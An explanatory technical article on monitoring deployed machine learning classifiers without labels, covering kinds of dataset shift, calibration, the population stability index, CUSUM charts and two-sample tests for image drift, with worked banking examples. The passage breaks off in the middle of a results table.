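# Estimating the accuracy of deployed machine learning models and detecting drift without labels

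## Why deployed models are monitored without labels

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers build one by fitting a model to examples whose correct classes, or labels, they know. Before release, they measure the model's accuracy, the share of inputs it classifies correctly, on reference data, which are labeled examples not used in training. Once in use, the model receives new inputs, called deployment data, which normally have no labels. The people, instruments and markets that produce these inputs keep changing. Drift is any change over time in the inputs, the labels or the relation between them. Monitoring means checking a model in use for signs that its measured accuracy no longer holds.

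Suppose a bank uses a classifier to predict whether a loan applicant will default within twelve months. On reference data of 10,000 past loans, the model was right 94% of the time, and 10% of the borrowers defaulted. The bank starts using the model in January. If a borrower defaults in April, the bank has a label for that loan in April, but it can't label a loan as non-defaulting until the full twelve months have passed. The labels that arrive during the year are therefore all defaults, and the bank can learn little about the model's accuracy from them. It can't score January's decisions until the following January, after making eleven more months of decisions with the same model.

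Even the late labels are incomplete. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, points out that a lender learns the outcome only for applicants it approved, which leaves a biased sample. The lender could grant loans to a randomly chosen group regardless of the prediction and track their repayment, but it would lose money on bad loans, and some borrowers would end up with debts they cannot repay. Acting on a prediction can also make the label impossible to observe. For example, when a fraud model blocks a card payment, the bank never learns whether the payment was fraudulent. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, list this problem alongside late and missing labels.

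A formula makes plain what the bank lacks. Write X for the input, Y for the label and f(x) for the class that the model predicts for an input x. Then

accuracy = Σ P(x) · P(Y = f(x) | x), summed over all inputs x.

Deployment data show how often each kind of application arrives, P(x), and the model supplies f(x). The remaining factor, the probability that the prediction for a given application is correct, depends on what borrowers will do over the coming year. Mougan Navarro notes that without some assumption about that probability, nobody can estimate the loss of performance from the inputs alone.

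### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

The usual assumptions come from splitting the joint distribution of inputs and labels, P(X, Y), into two factors. There are two ways to do it:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) · P(X) = P(X | Y) · P(Y).

According to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023), the split into P(Y | X) and P(X) suits problems where the inputs cause the label, as when debts contribute to default, and the split into P(X | Y) and P(Y) suits problems where the label causes the inputs, as when a disease causes symptoms. Each kind of shift is defined by which of these factors change and which stay the same.

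Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same. Mougan Navarro's example is a phone app that detects COVID-19 from the sound of a cough. Its developers collect recordings in quiet hospital rooms, but its users cough into their own phones, with a television on in the background and the recording starting halfway through the cough.

Under label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. During an influenza wave, for example, more of the patients in a waiting room have influenza, but those who have it show the same symptoms as before. González and colleagues give a simpler example, in which a model trained on handwritten decimal digits is then given binary numbers, so its inputs are only zeros and ones in the same handwriting.

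Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X). Mougan Navarro suggests that a flat in the city centre may have sold for far less during the pandemic than before it, although nothing about the flat had changed.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | At the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each kind of input occurs | The probability of each label for a given input | A new branch near a university brings in more student applications |
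| Label shift | How often each class occurs | The inputs within each class | More borrowers default, but defaulters' applications look as they always did |
| Concept shift | The probability of each label for a given input | Possibly the inputs | Household bills rise, and applicants with the same forms as last year default more often |

The categories in the table can overlap. Suppose that 40% of defaulters and 10% of repayers have missed a phone bill. If the default rate is 10%, 13% of applicants have missed a bill, and 31% of those default (0.04 out of 0.13). If the default rate doubles to 20% and nothing changes within the two classes, 16% of applicants have missed a bill, and half of those default. The label shift has therefore changed P(Y | X) as well as P(Y). To keep the terms distinct, González and colleagues reserve "concept shift" for cases in which P(X | Y) also changes.

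Unlabeled data may not reveal which kind of shift has occurred. In this example, the bank sees only that the share of applications with a missed phone bill rose from 13% to 16%. If label shift is the cause, the default rate is now 20%. If covariate shift is the cause, the old default probabilities still apply (31% with a missed bill, 7% without), and the default rate is only 10.7%. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot separate label shift from covariate shift. Telling them apart also requires knowledge of how the data arise.

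Concept shift is even harder to detect, because the inputs may not change at all. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) uses the term only where P(Y | X) changes and P(X) does not. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives an extreme case in which every label probability p in a two-class task becomes 1 − p. The inputs are unchanged, but a model that was right 94% of the time is now right 6% of the time.

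### Three different questions

A person who monitors a model may want to know whether the inputs have changed, what the accuracy is now, or whether the error rate has risen past a stated tolerance. These questions call for different methods, though people easily confuse them because all three sound like "is the model still working?"

Whether the inputs have changed depends only on P(X). A two-sample test, which checks statistically whether two sets of data come from the same distribution, can detect a change by comparing reference inputs with deployment inputs. The current accuracy is a number, and the estimation error is the absolute difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. The question about tolerance has a yes-or-no answer, and it is the one that decisions depend on. A yes means the shift is harmful, and the model's owner may then retrain the model, withdraw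 it, or retest a reliability claim, which is a stated upper bound on the model's failure probability in a stated use.

Suppose the bank's model is wrong about 4% of salaried applicants and 14% of self-employed ones, and that 80% of applicants in the reference data are salaried and 20% are self-employed. The overall error rate is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 14% = 6%. The bank tolerates a rise of two percentage points, to 8%.

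| Situation in use | Have the inputs changed? | Error rate | Past the tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% salaried, 20% self-employed, as in the reference data | No | 6.0% | No |
| 95% salaried, 5% self-employed | Yes | 4.5% | No |
| 65% salaried, 35% self-employed | Yes | 7.5% | No |
| 50% salaried, 50% self-employed | Yes | 9.0% | Yes |
| 80% and 20% as before, but a recession raises the errors to 7% and 19% | No | 9.4% | Yes |

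In two of the rows, the mix of applicants shifts by the same fifteen points, but the model gets better in one and worse in the other. The size of a change in the inputs therefore doesn't even show whether accuracy rose or fell. The recession is the worst case for the bank, and a test on the inputs can't detect it because the inputs don't change. Naveed and colleagues also conclude from their review that inputs can change without reducing performance, and that stable inputs don't guarantee a correct model.

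An accuracy estimate may not be precise enough to show whether a model's error rate is within the tolerated limit. If the limit is 8% and the estimated error rate is 7.8%, but the estimate may be off by one percentage point, the true rate could be above or below the limit.

### Confidence and calibration

Most classifiers output more than a class. They also give each class a probability, and the probability of the predicted class is the model's confidence. This is the one quantity available on deployment data that looks like information about correctness, and many label-free methods start from it. Whether it deserves any trust depends on calibration. A model is calibrated if predictions made with confidence p are right a fraction p of the time:

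P(Y = f(X) | confidence = p) = p, for every p that occurs.

The next table sorts 10,000 of the bank's predictions by confidence, first on the reference data and then during the recession, when the applications look the same as before but more of the predictions are wrong.

| Confidence | Predictions | Right on reference data | Right in the recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 500 | 350 (70%) | 300 (60%) |
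| 0.85 | 2,000 | 1,700 (85%) | 1,560 (78%) |
| 0.98 | 7,500 | 7,350 (98%) | 7,200 (96%) |
| All | 10,000 | 9,400 (94.0%) | 9,060 (90.6%) |

On the reference data, the model is perfectly calibrated at these three levels, and its average confidence equals its accuracy, 94.0%. In the recession, its average confidence is still 94.0%, because the model computes it from the inputs, which are the same. Using this figure as an estimate of accuracy now gives an error of 3.4 points. As González and colleagues stress, calibration is always specific to a particular set of data, and a classifier cannot in general be well calibrated on two samples that differ by label shift.

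### How good is an alarm?

A monitor that raises alarms has three properties worth measuring. The false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm at a check when there is nothing to detect. Power is the probability of an alarm at a check when there is a shift to detect. Detection delay is the time, or the number of inputs, between the start of the shift and the alarm.

Lowering the false-alarm rate also lowers the power and delays detection. Suppose the bank checks 100 applications each month and raises an alarm when the share of self-employed applicants is too far above 20% to be a chance deviation. With a false-alarm rate of 5% per check, the probability of at least one false alarm in twelve months without drift is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. If the true share rises to 25%, the power is about 36%, and the alarm comes on average at about the third check. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% reduces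 the probability of a false alarm in a year without drift to 11%, but it also reduces the power to 16% and increases the average wait to about six checks. More data makes this trade-off less severe. With 1,000 applications a month and a 5% false-alarm rate, the power to detect the same rise is 98%.

Whether an alarm is false depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. With the self-employed share at 25%, the inputs have certainly changed, so an alarm from a test on the inputs is correct. But the error rate has risen only from 6% to 6.5%, so the alarm is false for someone who wants to hear only about rises past the tolerance, and a larger sample makes such false alarms more frequent. The reason to accept these imperfect signals is detection delay, which is at least twelve months for a bank that relies on complete labels.

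### What practitioners monitor

The review by Naveed and colleagues covers 94 sources, 37 of them academic and 57 from the "gray" literature, mostly the websites of monitoring tools. The most commonly monitored properties are operational performance (response times, failures, cost), drift in the inputs, safety, and drift in the model's predictions. Computing either kind of drift requires no labels. Predictive performance also gets substantial attention. Concept drift, the review's term for a changing relation between inputs and outcomes, is the least commonly monitored property, appearing in two sources.

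Fifteen of the sources describe late or missing labels as a difficulty, and eight offer a way of dealing with them, usually a substitute measure. Because these are counts of publications and product descriptions, they cannot be used to estimate how many deployed models run without labels. They also partly reflect what companies advertise, since many of the sources are vendors' pages. Surveys come closer to daily practice. *ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring* (Zimelewicz, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2024) reports an international survey which found that many models in production are not monitored at all, and that existing monitoring mainly covers inputs, outputs and decisions. Among the 91 practitioners questioned for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025), declining model performance and setting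 alert thresholds were frequent problems. Respondents also complained of alert fatigue, in which people receive so many alarms that they stop reacting to them.

There is little evidence that the monitors work. Of the 78 sources in the 2026 review that present a method or a tool, 45 report no formal evaluation and only nine report one in live production. Naveed and colleagues want future evaluations to include detection delay, and they recommend checking substitute measures against real labels whenever the labels arrive. The check should include cases that raised no alarm. For the bank, this means checking the previous year's months without alarms each January, because any failures the monitor missed will be in those months.

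## A credit-scoring model checked every month

Many lenders assess applicants with a scorecard, a model that adds up points for attributes such as income or number of credit cards. The lender then converts the total into a probability of default. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes how a bank checks such a model before it knows whether borrowers have defaulted, by testing whether current applicants still resemble the people whose records it used to build the model.

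It usually does this in a monthly stability report. An analyst sorts the reference applicants and this month's applicants into the same score bands, then summarizes the difference between the two groups' shares in each band as one number, the population stability index (PSI). The report may repeat the calculation for each attribute, so the analyst can trace a change in the scores to its source.

### The population stability index

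For a single band, ln(new share / old share) is positive if the band has grown and negative if it has shrunk. Its average over the new applicants is Σ new × ln(new / old), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. This is zero when all the shares agree and positive otherwise, but its value depends on which sample comes first. Adding the same sum with the samples exchanged removes that dependence:

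PSI = Σ new × ln(new / old) + Σ old × ln(old / new) = Σ (new − old) × ln(new / old).

The two factors in each term of the last sum have the same sign, so growth in one band can't cancel shrinkage in another. Here is the calculation for four bands.

| Score band | Old share | New share | New − old | ln(new / old) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Second | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
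| Third | 30% | 25% | −0.05 | −0.182 | 0.009 |
| Highest | 20% | 15% | −0.05 | −0.288 | 0.014 |
| PSI | | | | | 0.064 |

Suppose that borrowers in the four bands default at rates of 22%, 10%, 6% and 4%, which gives an overall rate of 10% with the old shares. If those rates hold, the new shares raise the overall rate to 11.7%. Suppose instead that the applicants had become safer, with shares of 15%, 25%, 30% and 30%. The overall rate would fall to 8.8%, but the index would again be 0.064, so an analyst who sees only the index couldn't tell the two months apart.

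The index can also rise when the applicants have not changed. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a scorecard treats more than two credit enquiries in the last two months as a sign of risk. A new lender enters the market and looks up the whole population for its marketing. Everyone gains an enquiry, so the model rates them as riskier, although nobody's risk has changed. Conversely, the index for a scorecard that predicts whether customers in arrears will repay may stay the same while inflation reduces their ability to pay, because their recorded attributes have not changed.

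### The limits of 0.1 and 0.25

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the index and its customary limits to Lewis (1994). The bank does nothing if the index is below 0.10, investigates if it is between 0.10 and 0.25, and considers rebuilding the model if it is above 0.25. The same limits apply whether the portfolio has fifty borrowers or a million.

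Even without drift, two samples of applicants rarely have exactly the same shares, so the index is nearly always above zero. A short calculation gives its average. When the shares are close, ln(new / old) is roughly (new − old) / old, and the index is roughly Σ (new − old)² / old. If a band's true share is p and the samples contain n and m cases, the average of (new − old)² is p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/m). Dividing by p leaves (1 − p)(1/n + 1/m). Summing over B bands, whose true shares add up to 1, then gives

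average PSI without drift ≈ (B − 1) × (1/n + 1/m).

With ten bands, this is 0.018 for 1,000 cases in each sample and 0.18 for 100.

In his doctoral thesis, *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, Yurdakul (2018) set out to supply the error rates that the customary limits lack. Yurdakul and Naranjo (2020) derived the index's distribution, and Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026) credit them and extend their work to related measures in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*. Without drift, the index divided by (1/n + 1/m) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom. An analyst can use this to calculate how often an undrifted score will exceed any limit. The next table gives these rates for ten bands. Its 5% limits come from Yurdakul and Naranjo, and Ba (2026) reproduces them in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for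 Data Drift in Production AI Systems*.

| Cases in each sample | Average PSI without drift | Limit with 5% false alarms | Chance of passing 0.1 | Chance of passing 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.338 | 83% | 19% |
| 200 | 0.09 | 0.169 | 35% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.034 | practically none | practically none |

The index of 0.064 in the four-band example therefore means little without the sample sizes. With 100 cases in each sample, the index for four bands averages 0.06 even when there is no drift. With 1,000 cases in each, the average is 0.006 and the 5% limit is 0.016. An index of 0.064 is then clear evidence of drift, although the customary limits would put it in the lowest class.

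The approximation holds up reasonably well in simulations. Karasan and Hekimoğlu drew 10,000 pairs of samples without drift and found an average index of 0.0183, against 0.0180 in theory. (They give the sample size as 500, but 0.0180 is the theoretical value for 1,000.) With samples of 200, a nominal 5% test raised false alarms up to 6.1% of the time, and they recommend at least 400 cases in the smaller sample. The expected count in each band should also be at least five. If a band is empty, the logarithm in the formula is undefined, so the index can't be calculated.

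Ba warns of a more serious mistake in some formulas, which treat the old shares as exactly known and replace (1/n + 1/m) with 1/m. If the old shares come from a sample as small as the new one, this halves the limit. In Ba's simulations with five bands, it raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 32%.

### Portfolios at a South African bank

Small portfolios are common enough in banking for this to matter. Potgieter and colleagues simulated portfolios of 50 borrowers in ten risk categories, treating the old shares as fixed. The index reached 0.25 in 24% of these portfolios, though nothing had drifted. If a bank replaces the customary limits with a statistical test, very large portfolios trigger alarms over changes of no practical importance. With 100,000 cases in each sample and ten bands, the test's limit at the 5% significance level is 0.0003.

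Potgieter and colleagues therefore test whether the change exceeds a tolerated amount. The bank chooses a tolerance δ, the largest acceptable change in any category's share, and a multiple of it, here 2δ, that it considers serious. It then computes Σ (new − old)² / old from the new and old shares and compares the result with two limits. A result above the lower limit is amber, which calls for closer monitoring, and one above the higher limit is red, which calls for rebuilding the model. If the change is within δ, the chance of a red result is at most about 5%. If the categories' shares have changed by 2δ, the chance of at least an amber result is about 90%.

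The version of the paper revised in December 2025 applies the procedure to anonymized credit-risk models from a large South African financial services provider, covering retail and corporate portfolios. The portfolios range from 50 borrowers in five categories to 10,000 in twenty. For comparison, the paper also reports the PSI, with both the customary and the chi-square limits, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In the smallest portfolio, the new procedure moves to amber when the change is equivalent to about two borrowers per category and to red at about four. In the largest, the thresholds are 15 and 31.

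Those last figures show a weakness in the recommended settings, which tolerate very little change in a large portfolio. A category in the largest portfolio has 500 borrowers on average, so a change of 31 borrowers moves its share from 5% to about 5.3% or 4.7%. If every category changes by that much, the PSI is only about 0.004, far below 0.1. The tolerance is so small because the recommended δ is a multiple of the sampling error, which shrinks as the portfolio grows. A bank that would accept a change of one percentage point in a portfolio of any size has to set δ itself. Determining which procedure best identifies a model that has lost accuracy would require data on the borrowers' later defaults, not just the number of borrowers in each category.

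### Twenty-four monthly tests

A correct 5% limit gives each report a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the bank produces a report every month. The chance of at least one false alarm is 46% in twelve independent tests, as calculated in the previous section, and 1 − 0.95²⁴ = 71% in 24.

Testing more attributes makes false alarms more likely. If a report covers twenty independent attributes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a single month is 64%. Ba recommends the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The analyst sorts the p-values of the K attributes from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 5% × k/K, and reports drift in the k attributes with the smallest p-values. For independent tests, this keeps the expected share of false findings among the reported attributes to 5% or less. It does not stop false alarms from accumulating over the months.

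Real monthly tests are also not quite independent, because they all use the same reference sample. The dependence is much stronger if the bank tests every day on, say, the latest 1,000 applications, since consecutive tests then share most of their data. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022) point out in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* that false alarms in such a scheme can be orders of magnitude rarer than the nominal level suggests. The monitor is then less sensitive than the bank intended, and real drift goes undetected for longer. They argue that practitioners need control over the time until a false alarm, which averages 1/0.05 = 20 months for independent monthly tests at the 5% level.

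### Cumulative sums

The bank could make false alarms rarer by lowering each test's significance level, but it would then miss small, lasting changes, because each test leaves out evidence from earlier months. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the evidence from month to month. It is a kind of control chart, which plots a statistic over time and triggers an alarm when the statistic crosses a limit.

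Suppose the bank receives 100 applications a month, and 20% of its reference applicants were in the lowest score band. Sampling noise gives the monthly share a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The analyst first converts each month's share into standard deviations above the reference, z = (share − 20) / 4. The next step is to subtract an allowance of 0.5 and add the result to a running sum, which restarts from zero whenever it would become negative:

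S(this month) = max(0, S(last month) + z − 0.5).

The allowance is half the shift that the bank most wants to detect. Here that shift is a rise from 20% to 24%, or one standard deviation, so the allowance is 0.5. Without drift, z − 0.5 averages −0.5 and the sum keeps falling back to zero, whereas after a rise to 24%, z − 0.5 averages +0.5 and the sum climbs. The bank raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold of 3.

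| Month | Share in lowest band | z | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | −0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 21% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 25% | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 23% | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 26% | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 24% | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 7 | 26% | 1.50 | 3.50 (alarm) |

Testing each month separately for a rise at the 5% level would have raised no alarm in these seven months, because the share never exceeded the 26.6% threshold.

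The bank sets the threshold according to how often it is willing to accept a false alarm. With normally distributed noise, a threshold of 3 gives one false alarm in about 118 months on average, and a rise to 24% takes about six months to detect. Raising the threshold to 4 extends the time between false alarms to about 336 months and the detection delay to about eight months. Testing each month separately, at the same false alarm rate as the threshold of 3, would take about twelve months to detect the same rise.

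Even with an average of 118 months between false alarms, the chance of one within the first 24 months is roughly 18%, though that is much lower than 71%. The average also depends on an accurate reference share. If the 20% comes from 10,000 past loans, its standard error is 0.4 percentage points. If the true share is 20.4%, the chart adds the 0.4-point error every month, and the average time between false alarms drops from 118 months to about 74.

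### Detecting label shift from the scores

*Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (Evans and G'Sell, 2021) applies the same idea to individual inputs. Its CUSUM adds up the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation after the change divided by its probability before. (The term z − 0.5 above is this logarithm for normal noise and a shift of one standard deviation.) When both distributions are known, CUSUM has the shortest or close to the shortest average detection delay of any procedure with the same average time to a false alarm.

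In practice, nobody knows the distribution of a complicated input after a change. Under label shift, though, the classifier's own output is enough to calculate the ratio. Let a be the old default rate, b the new one, and s the model's predicted default probability for an application x. The inputs within each class stay the same, but defaulters are now b/a times as common and repayers (1 − b)/(1 − a) times as common. The ratio for x is the average of these two factors, weighted by the old probability that x belongs to each class:

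ratio(x) = s × b/a + (1 − s) × (1 − b)/(1 − a).

In the earlier example, the default rate doubles from 10% to 20% and the model's only input is whether an applicant has missed a phone bill. An applicant with a missed bill has s = 0.31 and a ratio of 1.23, and one without has s = 0.07 and a ratio of 0.97. The analyst adds the logarithm of the ratio to a running sum after each application, so there is no need to wait for the end of the month. These logarithms average −0.0035 per application before the change and +0.0037 after it. A model with more attributes separates the classes better, so its sum climbs faster after the change.

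When the new default rate b is unknown, as it usually is, Evans and G'Sell average the evidence over a range of possible values, using only a window of recent observations to keep the computation manageable. In their simulations of label shift, the method outperformed other detection procedures. They also applied it to real records of patients tested for dengue, where an outbreak makes the disease more common without changing its symptoms. But the predicted probabilities must have been calibrated before the change, and an alarm doesn't prove label shift, because covariate shift can produce the same inputs, as in the phone-bill example.

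### Monitoring feature attributions

A change in the attributes may have little effect on the model's predictions, or it may cancel out in the total score. Du Pisanie and colleagues note that one attribute can drift towards lower risk while another drifts towards higher risk, leaving the average predicted default probability unchanged. Mougan Navarro proposes monitoring feature attributions, which divide each prediction into contributions from the individual features. A common kind is the Shapley value, which averages a feature's effect on the prediction over the different orders in which the features could be added. For a linear model with independent features, the contribution is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its reference average.

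Suppose the bank's model gives a missed phone bill a weight of 1.8 on its internal scale and gives no weight to use of the bank's app. If app use rises from 20% to 60% of applicants, its PSI is 0.72, nearly three times the usual limit for rebuilding a model, but the attribution for app use is still zero for every applicant. If missed bills rise from 13% to 16%, their PSI is below 0.01, but their average attribution moves by 1.8 × 0.03 = 0.054 towards default.

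The analyst can compare old and new attributions with any two-sample test, including the kernel tests often used for images. The analyst can also train a second classifier to tell old cases from new ones, a method Cobb and Van Looveren describe for drift detection in general. If the classifier beats chance on cases it hasn't seen, the two distributions differ. Mougan Navarro reports that attributions were more sensitive indicators of changed model behavior than tests on the inputs, in both synthetic and real data. But the calculation uses only the inputs and the model, so the attributions won't change if a recession makes applicants default more often while their forms stay the same.

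## Image classifiers and tests for changed inputs

A loan application has perhaps twenty attributes, and an analyst can check each one. But a 32 by 32 pixel color photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and hardly any of them means much alone. If a camera goes out of focus, the average brightness of each pixel may barely change, so checking those averages could miss the problem.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of detecting shift in such data. The procedure reduces each image to a short list of numbers, then runs a two-sample test on the old and new lists. The reductions included principal component analysis (which keeps the directions in which images vary most), random projections, autoencoders (networks that compress an image and reconstruct it), and the outputs of the image classifier itself. Tests on raw pixels served as a baseline.

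### One test for each number

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares a single number across two samples. Let F(z) be the share of images for which the number is at most z. The test statistic is the largest gap between the old and new shares:

Z = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|.

If 30% of old images and 42% of new ones score at most 0.9, and the gap is nowhere larger, Z is 0.12.

With K numbers per image there are K tests, and each can give a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below α/K, where α is the overall false-alarm rate. This keeps the overall rate at or below α however the K numbers depend on each other. For n old and m new images, the usual large-sample approximation puts the limit at

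Z > √( ½ × ln(2K/α) × (1/n + 1/m) ).

The next table gives this limit for α = 5% and samples of equal size.

| Images in each sample | 1 number | 10 numbers | 784 numbers | 3,072 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.077 | 0.102 | 0.108 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.034 |

Detecting a gap one tenth as large takes a hundred times as many images. Correcting for 3,072 tests instead of running one takes only 3.2 times as many images to detect the same gap. The bigger difficulty with raw pixels is that a change in the images may not produce a large gap in any single pixel.

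A large reference set helps even when new images are scarce. With 1,000 new images and ten numbers, using 10,000 reference images instead of 1,000 lowers the limit from 0.077 to 0.057. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) reports a similar gain for kernel tests, so there is no reason to discard reference images just to make the samples equal.

Testing each number separately can't detect a change in how the numbers are related. Suppose two numbers are each 0 or 1 equally often, and that they always agree in the old images and always differ in the new ones. Neither number's own distribution has changed, so neither test detects the change. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in artificial data streams. Column-by-column tests missed every shift in two of five families of streams, while tests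 on all columns jointly missed none. The columns included the labels, which a monitor in use normally lacks. In a table from the online retailer Trendyol, the column-by-column test instead raised an alarm at every check, with or without drift. The cause was identifier-like columns, whose values differed between the reference rows and the current rows only because the rows came from different parts of the table.

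### Maximum mean discrepancy

A kernel test compares whole lists of numbers at once. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Rabanser and colleagues used k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for distant ones. They set σ to the median distance between images in the combined sample. For old images x and new images y, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

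MMD² = Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) / (n(n − 1)) + Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) / (m(m − 1)) − 2 Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ) / (nm),

where the first two sums leave out pairs of an image with itself. In words, it is the average similarity among old images, plus the average among new images, minus twice the average between old and new. If these averages are 0.60, 0.58 and 0.50, MMD² is 0.18. With this kernel and unlimited data, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

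The values MMD² takes by chance depend on the images, so there is no general table of limits. A permutation test finds the limit from the data. The analyst pools the images, randomly reassigns them to an "old" and a "new" group of the original sizes, and computes MMD² again. If 12 of 999 shuffles give 0.18 or more, the p-value is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 1.3%. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) explains that without drift, every assignment of the pooled images to the two groups is equally likely. The test therefore keeps its chosen false-alarm rate at any sample size, whereas the limits in the table above are approximations for large samples.

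The drawback of kernel tests is the amount of computation. Two samples of 1,000 images have about two million pairs to compare, and two samples of 10,000 have about 200 million. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues ran their kernel tests on at most 1,000 new images. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) removes the shuffles, which makes the test hundreds of times faster but reduces its power by about a factor of √2. Pullu and colleagues approximate the kernel with random features, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of rows. They ran this version on a table of 137.5 million rows.

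### A classifier that tells old from new

A second classifier that learns to tell old cases from new ones, like the one for feature attributions, also works on images. Its usual name is a domain classifier. The analyst trains it on half of each sample and counts its correct answers on the other half. Without drift, the number of correct answers among N held-out images follows a binomial distribution with probability ½:

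P(c correct) = N! / (c! (N − c)!) × (½)ᴺ.

With 1,000 held-out images, an accuracy above about 53% is significant at the 5% level. Small samples weaken this method because it needs data for both training and testing. With ten old and ten new images, for example, the classifier must learn the difference from five of each and then classify at least nine of the remaining ten correctly to reach significance. Because the test is two-sided, a result of at most one correct would also be significant.

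Unlike the other tests, the domain classifier also lets the analyst see what has changed. It gives every image a probability of being new, so the analyst can look at the images with the highest probabilities.

### The model's own outputs as a summary

Most neural classifiers end with a softmax, which converts a score for each class into probabilities that add up to one. A model with ten classes therefore already reduces each image to ten numbers. The model has been trained to discard differences between images that don't help to separate the classes and to keep the information its predictions depend on.

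There is also a theoretical reason to use these outputs, which comes from a method called black box shift detection. Lipton had published it with other colleagues shortly before *Failing Loudly*. The share of images that the model assigns to class i is

P(f(X) = i) = Σ P(f(X) = i | Y = j) × P(Y = j), summed over the true classes j.

Under label shift, the first factor, P(f(X) = i | Y = j), stays the same because the images within each class do. Suppose a model recognizes 90% of cats and mistakes 20% of dogs for cats. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, it predicts "cat" for 55% of images. If the share of cats falls to 30%, it predicts "cat" for 41%. Any change in the class shares changes the distribution of predictions if the matrix of these probabilities is invertible. A model that predicts "cat" for half of the cats and half of the dogs fails this condition, so its predictions carry no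 information about the class shares.

Rabanser and colleagues tested two ways to detect changed inputs from a classifier's outputs. One compares how often the model predicts each class on the original and new data, using the chi-squared statistic Σ (observed − expected)² / expected. The other runs a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the softmax output for each class.

Both versions miss changes that leave the distribution of the model's outputs the same. If a model has learned to ignore backgrounds, the test may miss a new background, which does no harm. But it can also miss a harmful change. Suppose a model correctly reads all 100 fours and 100 nines in a set of 1,000 handwritten digits. People's handwriting then changes so that the model confidently reads 20 of the fours as nines and 20 of the nines as fours. It still predicts 100 of each with the same confidence, but its accuracy has dropped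 by four percentage points. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are easy to construct, but guess that they are rare unless someone causes them on purpose. They don't offer the method as a defense against attacks.

### Ten simulated shifts

Rabanser and colleagues ran their main experiments on two standard image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains grayscale handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, and CIFAR-10 contains color photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. For each dataset, they altered the test images and compared them with unaltered validation images.

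The researchers simulated ten shifts. Three added random (Gaussian) noise with a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 100 to images whose pixel values run from 0 to 255. Three rotated, moved and enlarged the images to different degrees. One made adversarial changes, which are small alterations designed to mislead the model, and one removed images of class 0. The last two combined a medium image change with missing classes. Each shift affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images, and they repeated every test on five random splits of the data. With two collections, three percentages and five splits, this gave 30 runs for each shift at each sample size, from 10 to 10,000 new images. The significance level was 5%.

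| Test | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs, Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Predicted classes, chi-squared | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |

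The entries are the shares of shifts detected. The softmax test was the best overall, and anyone who runs a classifier already has the outputs it uses. Testing only the predicted class was much less effective. The researchers were surprised that separate tests with the Bonferroni correction did about as well as kernel tests.

Pullu and colleagues repeated the tests on raw pixels and random projections, but not the softmax test. Their results differed from the originals by 3 to 5 percentage points on average, so the part of the study they repeated replicated.

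The averages hide very large differences between the shifts. These are the softmax test's results for six of them:

| Shift | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small noise | 0% | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Large noise | 17% | 63% | 87% | 100% |
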